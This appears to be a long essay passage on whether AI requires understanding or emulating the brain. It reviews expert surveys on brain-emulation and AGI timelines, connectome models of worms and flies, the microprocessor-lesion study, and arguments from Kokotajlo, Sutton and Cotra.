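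This history is strong evidence against Markram's timetable but weaker evidence against Kurzweil's law. The Human Brain Project received little more than half the planned money and changed its goals after two years. A promise one laboratory leader made while seeking funds is also a poor guide to what a whole field could achieve.

Projects that promised data have done better. The United States began its BRAIN Initiative in 2013, the same year as the European project, but its planners concentrated on tools for recording neurons and on a census of cell types. By the end of 2023, researchers it funded had published an atlas of cell types across the entire mouse brain. They could plan that work because they knew how to sequence the genes active in a cell and could calculate how many cells they needed, whereas Markram could not calculate how much more biology his model required.

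### Two predictions with deadlines

In his 2010 dispute with Myers, Kurzweil responded to press reports that he expected scientists to reverse engineer the brain by 2020. He said he had given them two decades, until 2030, and only to understand the brain's "basic principles of operation". He never listed those principles or explained how to tell when scientists understood them, so his supporters and critics will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether his prediction came true.

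Allen and Greaves ended their essay by predicting that at the end of the century, "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near". It is too early to check this prediction, which concerns machines more than brains. Their expectation for neuroscience was less precise. According to a summary by AI Impacts, they held that neuroscience would have to accelerate massively to reach sufficient understanding by 2045.

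Neuroscientists have since given a rough estimate of how far they have come. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed in April and May 2025 to 280,225 people who had published in neuroscience journals in the previous ten years. Only 1.4% of the people who received the email responded. One question asked what percentage of the brain, including its anatomy and function, scientists understood, from 0 ("We know nothing at all") to 100 ("We know absolutely everything"). The median of the 2,480 answers was 30%, but the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

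A single survey cannot show whether understanding is accelerating. An answer of 30% in 2025 is compatible with steady growth from zero in 1900, which would reach 100% around 2315. It is also compatible with understanding doubling every twenty years from then on, which would reach 100% around 2060. Repeating the survey every five years would help, but what counts as 100% may grow as scientists discover new things to explain, so the percentage could fall while knowledge increased.

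The respondents were still optimistic about the long run. About 54% agreed that neuroscience would make it possible to understand the human being fully, and 38% thought it could explain the existence of subjective experience, or would one day. Molecular and cellular neuroscientists were more optimistic than clinical ones. Respondents were not asked for a date on any of these questions.

### When neuroscientists expect a brain emulation

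Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, did ask for dates. Between August and October 2024 they surveyed researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and people who had submitted work in the previous three years to COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered the engram researchers $75 and the conference group $20 for a survey lasting about 20 minutes. They received 33 responses from 273 working addresses in the first group and 279 from 3,830 in the second. Of these 312 respondents, 230 answered every mandatory question.

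The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal processes so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. For each of three species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated the brain of at least one member. The medians were as follows.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
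|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The ranges show how uncertain the typical respondent was, and the human range covers 125 years. The dates are approximate because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. The list also included "never". Only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human brain below 10%.

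The respondents do not seem to have extrapolated a steady exponential in the number of neurons. The median forecasts put 20 years between the worm and the mouse, which has about 250,000 times as many neurons (18 doublings). They put 60 years between the mouse and the human, which has about 1,150 times as many neurons as the mouse (10 doublings). The implied doubling time therefore rises from just over one year to about six. One explanation is that respondents expect progress to slow, as the complexity brake implies. Another is that they think the worm is delayed by missing knowledge that, once found, will also help with the mouse. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still cannot emulate the animal. The step from mouse to human also brings problems that have little to do with complexity, since experimenters cannot treat people as they treat mice.

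These dates are much later than the trend in mapping costs alone would suggest. At the historical rate, the price of a human connectome would fall to about $100 billion around 2060, about 65 years before the median date for a human emulation. The typical respondent seems either to regard a map as only part of what an emulation requires or to expect mapping to progress more slowly than it has so far.

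### Disagreement about how memory is stored

Emulating a particular brain requires knowing which details store its memories. In 2016, a prominent review claimed a "clear consensus" that memories are stored in specific groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this consensus by asking whether long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details, and 70.5% of respondents agreed.

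Respondents disagreed about what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a static snapshot of a brain. The researchers listed features ranging from the quantum states of molecules to structures about 500 nanometres across, and asked which were necessary. Most respondents thought atomic details unnecessary and the largest structures necessary. A majority also thought that the types and locations of individual biomolecules would matter in at least some cases. This can be consistent with the view that synaptic strengths hold the memory, because a synapse's strength depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has. But an electron microscope image of the wiring does not show most of those molecules, so reading a memory could require far more data than a connectome provides.

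Respondents also disagreed about whether it is theoretically possible to read at least one specific memory from a complete static map of the brain, including its biomolecules; 45.6% thought it was, while 32.1% did not. Their median estimate was a 41% probability that a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and then cold storage would retain enough information to decode some memories. Few respondents gave an answer close to that median, because the estimates clustered around 10% and 75%.

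Specialists did not lean clearly one way, so expertise did not settle the matter. Engram researchers gave a median of 30% and the conference group 50%, a difference small enough to be due to chance with so few specialists. Respondents' ratings of their own knowledge of memory were also almost unrelated to their answers. Their answers did correlate (0.76) with their guesses about what other neuroscientists would say, so people on each side tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them.

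The median estimate of the chance that scientists could in theory emulate a preserved brain was 40% if they had only general recordings from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from that animal's cells while it was alive. Navarro-Peña and colleagues contrasted the 62% with their own finding that about 22% of neuroscientists agreed that "mental uploading" would happen. The two numbers are not comparable, because the first is a median probability under favourable assumptions and the second is a share of people. The larger survey also included many clinical and cognitive neuroscientists, whereas most respondents in the smaller one came from a conference where brain modelling is common.

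### When AI experts expect human-level AI

AI researchers give much earlier dates for machines that match or exceed people. In a 2023 survey described in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI, because it includes physical tasks. The median had been 2060 a year earlier, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), so the forecast is not very stable.

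In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a similar question, forecasting when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century moves the date for even odds to about 2057.

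Some forecasters expect important steps much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They are a small group who share a model of AI progress, and they are forecasting ability in one profession.

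| Forecasters | Event | Date for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | Emulation of a human brain | 2125 |
| AI researchers in the survey described by 80,000 Hours, 2023 | AI better or cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | About 2057 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

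Recent experience suggests that AI experts' predicted dates are more likely to be too late than too early. In a December 2024 survey discussed in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. Nobody can check the neuroscientists' predictions this way yet, because their earliest median date, for a 10% chance of a worm emulation, is 2035.

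The gap between the neuroscientists' date of 2125 and the AI experts' dates of 2047 or 2057 suggests that AI experts do not think engineers must copy a human brain first. If they did, they would have to expect a human emulation about seventy years before neuroscientists do. The median neuroscientist sees a 10% chance of one by 2075, which is still later than the AI experts' dates for even odds.

But the wording of the questions may account for part of the gap. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, instead of every task. The date for a 50% chance was then 2116, almost as late as the one for human brain emulation. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so wording alone moved the answer by 69 years.

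We can also infer less from the gap about understanding the brain than about copying it. Unlike human-level AI, an emulation has to reproduce one individual's behaviour, including their memories. Neuroscientists might discover principles useful for AI long before anyone can emulate a person. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2047 could believe that it needs no more neuroscience, or that the few discoveries it needs will arrive in time.

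An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked about this more directly. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. When asked which approaches would contribute most, with several choices allowed, roughly four in ten chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience and about three in ten chose whole brain emulation. Many AI experts therefore expected neuroscience to help, but their answers don't show that they considered it necessary. They responded in 2012 and 2013, before large language models existed.

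## Whether complete data about a circuit explains it

The 1986 wiring diagram of *C. elegans* has not been enough to emulate the worm. Biologists may be missing other data, or they may have no good way to turn data into understanding. Researchers have investigated both possibilities, but with different goals. Some try to predict which neurons will respond to an event and how strongly. Some try to reproduce behaviour, such as walking. Others want to explain what problem a circuit solves and by what steps. A model that meets one of these goals may not meet the others.

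### A chip with no missing data

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a circuit for which complete data were available, the MOS 6502 processor. This 1970s chip was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, much as anatomists trace neurons. A simulator based on this map gives the voltage on every wire while the chip runs a game. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

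Jonas and Kording also knew what a satisfying explanation of the processor would look like, so they could check whether the methods led towards it. Computer science students learn this explanation as undergraduates. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that control its other parts. Those signals might make one part add two numbers held in small stores called registers. Each part consists of simpler circuits, which are made of transistors.

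Neuroscientists often use lesions to infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording began with the same method, disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped only one or two games, and some of these were necessary only for Donkey Kong. They do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as helping to add binary digits, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that they were specialized for Donkey Kong.

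Tuning curves were just as misleading. A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate depends on something in the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five examples they presented directly controlled it. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

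Jonas and Kording also looked at connections within the chip. An algorithm for sorting neurons into types by their wiring had found several types of transistor in one region. Some groups made sense, including one whose members store digital information. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not show how it carries out an instruction. Granger causality is a method for inferring that one region influences another if the first region's past activity improves predictions of the second's. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the reverse influence in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

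Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six shared patterns, like those neuroscientists look for in large recordings. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading from and writing to memory. Both are real features of the chip, but knowing about them doesn't explain how it computes.

A chip is a poor stand-in for a brain in many ways. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas brains evolved. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors do. Most brains can lose a neuron without much harm, but disabling any one of 44% of the chip's transistors stopped every game. Jonas and Kording acknowledged such differences but argued that many of them should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small, has one kind of component, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment.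 They saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

The 6502 can run any program, which weakens the comparison. Donkey Kong and Pitfall run on the same wiring and differ in the instructions held in memory, so no transistor could have been specific to either game. Many circuits in small animals serve a particular behaviour, so lesions there can reveal more. Jonas and Kording also simulated only the start of each game, and they thought lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Their results show that popular methods can mislead even with complete data, but better-chosen experiments might have revealed much more.

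The simulator reproduced the chip's activity and ran the games, and to build it, people needed to know only the chip's wiring and how a single transistor behaves. This fits Robin Hanson's view that people can copy a system without knowing why it works. But neuroscientists do not yet know how most neurons process their inputs.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Jonas and Kording thought the chip was closer in scale to *C. elegans* than to a mouse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's original wiring map took 15 years to make and was a composite of five animals. Better maps now exist, but Emmons wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (2024) that biologists still had only incomplete descriptions of the circuits behind the worm's behaviour and did not know what many of its neurons do.

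This is partly because a map of synapses omits much of what determines how signals travel. It does not reliably show how strong a connection is, how quickly it acts or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. For example, one of the worm's temperature-sensing neurons has the machinery to inhibit a particular partner, yet it excites that partner by releasing a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and some drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender. Connections also change with experience and the animal's state. The map also doesn't show the electrical properties of individual neurons, which vary widely in the worm. Some neurons fire spikes, but most seem to use smoothly varying voltages.

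Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much these omissions matter. They used light to activate one neuron every 30 seconds while filming the responses of the others. Their recordings from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, estimating the sign of each connection from gene activity and making standard assumptions about timing.

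The wiring was informative, since neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But Randi and colleagues found that the predicted sizes were less accurate than guessing the average response every time (*R*² was below zero).

They then let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the map. The predictions improved but remained poor, so missing strengths and signs could not fully explain the mismatch. The researchers also tested mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better, as expected if signals outside the synapses cause part of the mismatch. The predictions were still poor, perhaps because the simulation's equations were too simple. The responses were also hard to predict because the same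 pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next. The worms could not move during the recordings, and their strain was less active than normal worms.

*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* points to a similar gap. It simulated the worm's network and found groups of neurons that act together. These groups differed from those in the measured atlas, although the simulation and the atlas did not cover exactly the same neurons.

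Models do better when researchers fit them to recordings of neural activity. Simeon and colleagues' artificial networks could predict activity for about 20 seconds. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a fitted model of a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, also has a body with 96 muscles. Its builders adjusted the synapses of 136 neurons until their activity resembled recordings, and the virtual worm then zigzagged towards an attractive chemical. But they could check only five neurons individually against electrical recordings, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

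The data on the worm are far from complete, so the worm provides weaker evidence than the chip does that understanding lags behind data. In 2023 researchers proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model based on those measurements still failed, missing data would be a much less likely explanation.

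### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

The best evidence that wiring can reveal function comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled 127,400 neurons in a fruit fly's brain using the connectome and a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Every model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. When neuron *j* fires, the voltage of neuron *i* changes by

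*w* × *s*ⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ,

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and *s*ⱼ is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The strength of a single synapse, *w*, is the same throughout the brain. It was the only number the researchers were free to adjust. They took the other electrical properties from earlier work and gave every neuron the same values.

They mainly tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons on one side made the MN9 on the opposite side fire more strongly, which is consistent with how real flies curve the proboscis towards food. The model also identified all ten cell types that earlier experiments had shown to respond to sugar. It correctly predicted that eight of them can trigger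 MN9 but missed the other two.

A broader test covered 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. Shiu and colleagues activated each type in the model at 50 spikes a second and recorded whether MN9 fired. They then used light to activate the same types in living flies and watched the proboscis.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
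| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because only 14 types made the proboscis extend, and predicting "no" every time would have been correct for 87%. The model's positive predictions are more impressive. Of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension, 10 did, compared with 13% of all 106 types. It missed four of the 14 types that caused extension.

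The result depended on the specific wiring. With the real connections, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in only one of 100. The model also worked for a second behaviour, antennal grooming. Activating touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae switched on a small set of neurons that matched the known grooming circuit.

Some of the model's mistakes had identifiable causes. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that itself inhibits part of the feeding circuit, so it may trigger feeding by lifting that inhibition. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, leaving Phantom no activity to suppress. The model also missed the strong effect that another cell type, Usnea, has on feeding. Disrupting a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides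 had the same effect as silencing the neuron, and the model contains no neuropeptides.

The fly model probably succeeded where the worm model struggled partly because its task was easier. Shiu and colleagues asked whether a motor neuron would fire at all, while Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of responses throughout the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues warned that their predicted firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. Feeding and grooming are also well-studied reflexes with fairly direct routes from sensation to movement. A fly's choice between food and a mate, or its memory of a smell, would depend more on the chemical signals and learning that the model leaves out.

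Within those limits, the model predicts activity and partly explains the behaviour. It identifies a route from taste to movement and shows which neurons along it matter. Researchers still have to work out what each step computes.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, paused to groom itself and began to eat. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body.

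Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) was more cautious. The team included Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, and used his model as the brain. The body was an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events such as contact with sugar into activity in the brain model's sensory neurons. It then uses the activity of a few output neurons to direct the body, whose movements change what the fly senses next.

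Those few neurons set the walking speed, steer, or start grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain towards the body. In Eon's system, separate controllers turn the commands into leg movements. Other researchers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each signal would affect the body. The team also included a model of the visual system, but called its activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on the simulated fly's behavior.

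*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique published about two weeks later, argued that the controllers produced most of what viewers found lifelike. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord translate the brain's commands into coordinated movements, and Eon simulated none of them. The critique suggested that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced with a short script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar and otherwise walks forward.

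The brain model still determined which behaviour occurred, and there is independent evidence, from the 2024 experiments, that it uses roughly the right neurons for feeding and grooming. The video adds little to that evidence, because realistic movement does not require a connectome. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained to copy the movements of real flies.

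### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. One artificial network converted sensations from the fly's body into inputs for the worm's neurons, and another converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The researchers kept the worm's network fixed and trained the two artificial networks by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rewarding them for matching the leg movements of real flies.

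The fly learned to walk. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain a plan for coordinating six of them, and the trained networks must have supplied most or all of that coordination. Brunton and colleagues compared the worm's neurons to the reservoir in reservoir computing, a technique that ESA's *The Connectome of a Fly as a Computational Reservoir* (2024) explains. A reservoir is a pool of neurons, usually with random connections, that transforms incoming signals and briefly retains traces of them. Engineers keep the pool's connections fixed and train only the part that turns its activity into an output.

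The team wrote that a random network would have worked equally well, but did not test one. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked for that comparison, along with versions that had shuffled wiring or used something simpler than a nervous system. One reviewer also asked whether the model was meaningless. Worms bend rhythmically to crawl and flies step rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm. A task such as visual navigation might have been much harder for those circuits.

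The sphinx's method differs from Eon's. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon described hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Both use trained software between the neurons and the legs, so good walking does not show that the neurons are right. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body this way. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

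The criticism does not apply to Shiu's original study. Nobody trained that model to feed or groom, and it stopped working when the researchers scrambled its wiring. One reviewer asked how the sphinx's creators could have recognised a meaningless model if they had not built it to be absurd. Scrambling the wiring is one good test, and Shiu and colleagues had already used a second, comparing the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons in the model with the results of the same experiments in living animals.

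### Flies that play video games

The male fly connectome includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked. Soon after its release, programmers began connecting it to games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* describes a project that the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced on 6 September 2026. Each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates the simulated fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. When the player takes damage, the software stimulates two dopamine neurons to discourage whatever the fly has just done. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, another programmer, Jessica Paquette, used the connectome to control Mario, who jumped and ran into walls.

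Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full path from sensation through the fly's nervous system to movement. In Beat Saber, the player slices blocks in time to music. The developer of the fly version said it was overtrained on one song and failed on others, so it seems to have largely memorised a sequence of movements instead of responding to the blocks. Mineault wrote that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects that trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own connections.

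He welcomed the public interest and thought some science might come of it. But he thinks that making an intact connectome sense and act in a continuous loop is still a research problem. A hobbyist project described in *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) attempts such a loop. It simulates every neuron in the male map with the settings from Shiu's model, takes input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. Unlike the Doom and Mario projects, it also sends signals from the machine's motion sensors back to the simulated fly. But the software reduces the activity of the leg motor neurons to one speed for the left side and one for the right, which the machine's mechanical legs turn into steps.

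### From a working model to an explanation

The table separates what each project achieved.

| Project | Predicting activity | Reproducing behaviour | Explaining a computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip simulator, as analysed by Jonas and Kording | Complete | Complete for the start of three games | No, using methods from neuroscience |
| Wiring-based worm model tested by Randi and colleagues | Poor | Not tested | No |
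| BAAIWorm | Good for overall patterns, after fitting | Crawling towards a chemical | Little |
| Fly-brain model of Shiu and colleagues | Good for feeding and grooming circuits | Triggers for two behaviours, without a body | Partial |
| Virtual fly of Eon Systems | No new test | Several behaviours, with separate movement controllers | No |
| *The digital sphinx* | Not a goal | Walking, after training | No |
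| Game demonstrations of September 2026 | Not tested | Limited play, often after training | No |

The first column may fill up quickly for small animals. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that scientists could fully emulate the brains of a fruit fly and a zebrafish in three to eight years. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey was far less optimistic, giving even odds of a worm emulation by 2045. A good emulation would let researchers repeat an experiment millions of times and change any neuron they liked. But Jonas and Kording could already do the equivalent with the chip, and it did not give them an explanation.

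In *Brain theory*, the physicist Krioukov (2014) used a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, to illustrate why complete data may not explain a circuit. The pendulum's motion looks hopelessly complicated but follows a few simple laws. He thought someone who knew little physics would have almost no chance of finding those laws quickly, even with complete recordings. Krioukov suspected that the brain also follows simple laws that nobody has recognised. He based this mainly on the history of physics, which is a weak guide to a system that evolved.

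The explanation for how the fly's internal compass works came before the data on its wiring. The compass is a ring of neurons with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Theorists had proposed rings like this in the 1990s to explain how rats keep track of direction. Researchers saw the moving patch in flies in 2015, and connectomes later showed in detail how the connections could move it, which was excellent evidence for the explanation.

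Jonas and Kording thought that the right hypothesis about a brain would be fairly easy to test but hard to find, because the number of possible hypotheses is enormous. They wrote that if the brain is simple, somebody can guess a model and experiments can correct it, but that otherwise the guesses may never converge. More data can help scientists eliminate wrong guesses faster, but how many guesses they will need depends on how much of the brain works as neatly as the fly's compass.

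## AI built without an account of the brain

Engineers have made most of AI's progress since 2011 without the explanations of neural circuits that neuroscientists are still seeking. The people who expected this gave different reasons, which imply different limits on how far AI can advance without more help from neuroscience.

### Birds and aircraft

Allen and Greaves argued that nobody can copy a brain without understanding it, just as a diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also used birds, but to argue that there is no need to copy a brain. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane when people did not yet know how buzzards could glide from horizon to horizon without flapping, and there is still no complete theory of flapping flight.

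Kokotajlo suspected that early aviators had mainly been waiting for a strong, light engine. He and an assistant collected data on the power and weight of historical engines, and found that powered flight arrived about when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He thought insight and experiment determined who flew first but not the decade in which it happened.

Kokotajlo thought larger networks and longer training would make a working AI design easier to find, just as more powerful engines do for aircraft. With more power, some crude and wasteful designs become good enough to fly. More power doesn't make every design work, however, and Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with 100 times as much.

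He also argued that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain could match human intelligence. A smaller, more complicated brain would still have had evolutionary advantages, because one ten times as large would use ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal. If a complicated brain is equally likely whether AI is easy or hard, finding one does not change the odds. A sceptic therefore has to name a particular property of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that engineers will not find it soon.

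I think this is a good answer to any general appeal to complexity, including the one Allen and Greaves made.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, because it is a single case. Aircraft design also drew on birds. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. They used a principle that can be written in a few equations, without copying birds' feathers, flapping or muscle.

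### General methods and hand-built knowledge

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a similar lesson from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He described how researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, only for simpler methods with more computation to overtake them. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

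Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Built-in knowledge gives a program an immediate advantage, but that advantage stays roughly fixed. A method that can use more computation improves every year. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving this way.

Richard Sutton agreed with Allen and Greaves about complexity, calling the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". But he concluded that researchers should build methods that can discover those contents instead of trying to put them into machines. If he is right, the brain's complexity is a reason for AI researchers not to wait for neuroscience.

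Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings of Sutton's essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. The "soft" reading is that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Sutton's examples support only the soft reading, since the past successes of scale do not show that it will be enough for every remaining ability. Rogers also asks whose knowledge is involved, which is a fair question because language models learn from text that people wrote. That text contains people's knowledge of the world but very little about how brains work.

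### The brain as a guide to computation

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so a blind search can find an intelligent design given enough computation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimates on quantities from biology, which she called anchors, and did not try to copy the brain's design.

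Two of the anchors are simple multiplications. She assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so in its first billion seconds (32 years) it performs 10²⁴. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed 10⁴ calculations a second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ calculations. For her other estimates, she imagined training an artificial network with 2020 methods.

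| Anchor | Cotra's median estimate of the calculations needed |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

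The estimates for networks come from the formula

training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*,

where *F* is the number of calculations per second of experience, *H* is the number of seconds of experience in each example, and *N* is the number of examples. A larger network needs more examples. Learning to finish a sentence gives feedback almost at once, but learning to run a company may take a year to give any, which makes *H* about 30 million times as large.

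Cotra gave a 90% probability that 2020's algorithms would need no more computation than her evolution estimate. She wrote that researchers can build ordinary neural networks without understanding much about how the brain works. The genome anchor is an exception. It assumes a compact rule that generates a much larger network, and she doubted that researchers could design such a rule quickly, partly because they might first have to learn how the genome builds a brain.

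Cotra combined these estimates with forecasts of computing costs and gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected the method. He argued that brains and computers use calculations so differently that the number one needs is a poor guide to the number the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will be able to draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find cheaper methods than Cotra had assumed, which would make her dates too late. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended the estimates as limits on when AI might arrive, not as an exact date.

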